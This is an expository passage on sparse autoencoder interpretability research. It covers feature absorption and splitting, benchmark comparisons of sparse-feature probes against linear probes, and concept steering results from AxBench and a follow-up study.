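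Researchers call it absorption when a general feature, such as "animal", does not activate on texts covered by a more specific one, such as "dog". If a fifth of the texts about animals are about dogs, the "animal" feature activates on only 80% of the texts about animals. Someone who reads those examples would reasonably call it an animal feature and not notice that it misses dogs.

Feature splitting happens when the dictionary grows. With enough features, the autoencoder can give each breed its own feature and reconstruct breed-specific details with one active feature instead of two. If there are 20 equally common breeds, each feature activates on 5% of the texts about dogs, and the label "dog" is spread over 20 features, each with a clear meaning. Chanin and colleagues studied both problems in 2024. Both can occur even when there are enough units, so a larger dictionary may not remove them.

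### Sparse features against plain probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features make labels easier to read. They collected 113 yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. They built a sparse probe by fitting a linear probe to the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes. They compared it with five ordinary methods trained directly on the layer's activity, from linear probes to small neural networks.

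To imitate a user who can't see the test data, they picked the best method for each label on validation data, once with the sparse probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 labels, and including the sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. The sparse probes also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, rare labels, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data.

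Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for sparse features. Kantamneni and colleagues traced much of the difference to how each method combined information from a text's tokens. The table shows how often the sparse probe performed better in their comparisons.

| What each side could use | Sparse probe wins |
|---|---|
| both sides: the last token | 2.2% |
| sparse probe: each feature's maximum over the text; ordinary probes: the last token | 19.6% |
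| both sides: the last token or a combination of all tokens | 8.7% |

They also mention a positive result by Gallifant and colleagues, who used all the features and several tokens on safety-related datasets but compared this method only with ordinary probes of a single token.

If a probe trained on an autoencoder's features does worse than an ordinary probe, that is only weak evidence against the claim that autoencoders undo the spread. The features are computed from the layer's activity, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about a label than the activity does. At most, they could make the label easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves note that even a model's true features might help a linear probe only mildly.

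Some labels could be identified from a single feature. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, and another identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. But probes with more features did better on average, so many labels were still spread across several features in the dictionary.

The "living room" feature was also narrower than its score suggests. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it responded to the English phrase but not to the French one. A feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 mainly responded to full stops. In that dataset, AI texts tended to end with a full stop and human texts with a space.

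This last discovery exposed a flaw in the data. Other features helped reveal wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Ordinary probes could have revealed both problems, but sparse features come with ready-made tools for inspecting them one at a time.

### Sparse features against other ways of steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for reading and setting labels. (This is not the Wu who studied StyleGAN2's channels.) It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The supervised methods got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept, written by a language model, and half without it. To score steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings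 of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any 0 gives 0.

| Method | Reading the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to read and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference of class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| sparse feature, chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
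| sparse feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| counts of the words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

In *AxBench*, the linear probe detected concepts as well as the class averages did but was less than half as effective at steering the model's output. The noise corrections in the probe's weights could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't test this.

Sparse features did badly at both reading concepts and steering when the researchers chose them by description. Choosing them with labelled examples fixed the problem for reading but not for steering. Word counts were almost as good at reading, so the concepts were easy to recognise from the words alone, which makes the reading results less impressive.

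For every method, stronger steering made the answers follow their instructions less well. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain the sparse features' weak results. The automatic system that wrote the descriptions tends to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on that admission. They looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens. They kept tags with enough posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and took the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

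To steer, they set the chosen feature to a fixed value α and kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so that no other information was lost. Since the decoder is linear, this amounts to

x → x + (α − fⱼ)vⱼ

where vⱼ is the feature's column of V. Like steering with class averages, it adds a single direction, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is.

Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but not to the prompting score. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because these models are trained to follow instructions. Even without the filter for effects on the output, their method found features that caused the tagged concept surprisingly often. Features from both more and less sparse autoencoders worked, contrary to an earlier finding that high sparsity matters.

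The reply shows that some sparse features control a concept well and that the earlier test chose its features badly, but not that a sparse feature exists for every label someone might want. *AxBench* started from a list of concepts and needed a feature for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matching pairs. They also relied on labelled posts, which removes the autoencoder's main advantage of not needing labels. A fairer test would fix a list of tags in advance, use the same posts for both the autoencoder and the class averages, and count the tags for which each method fails.
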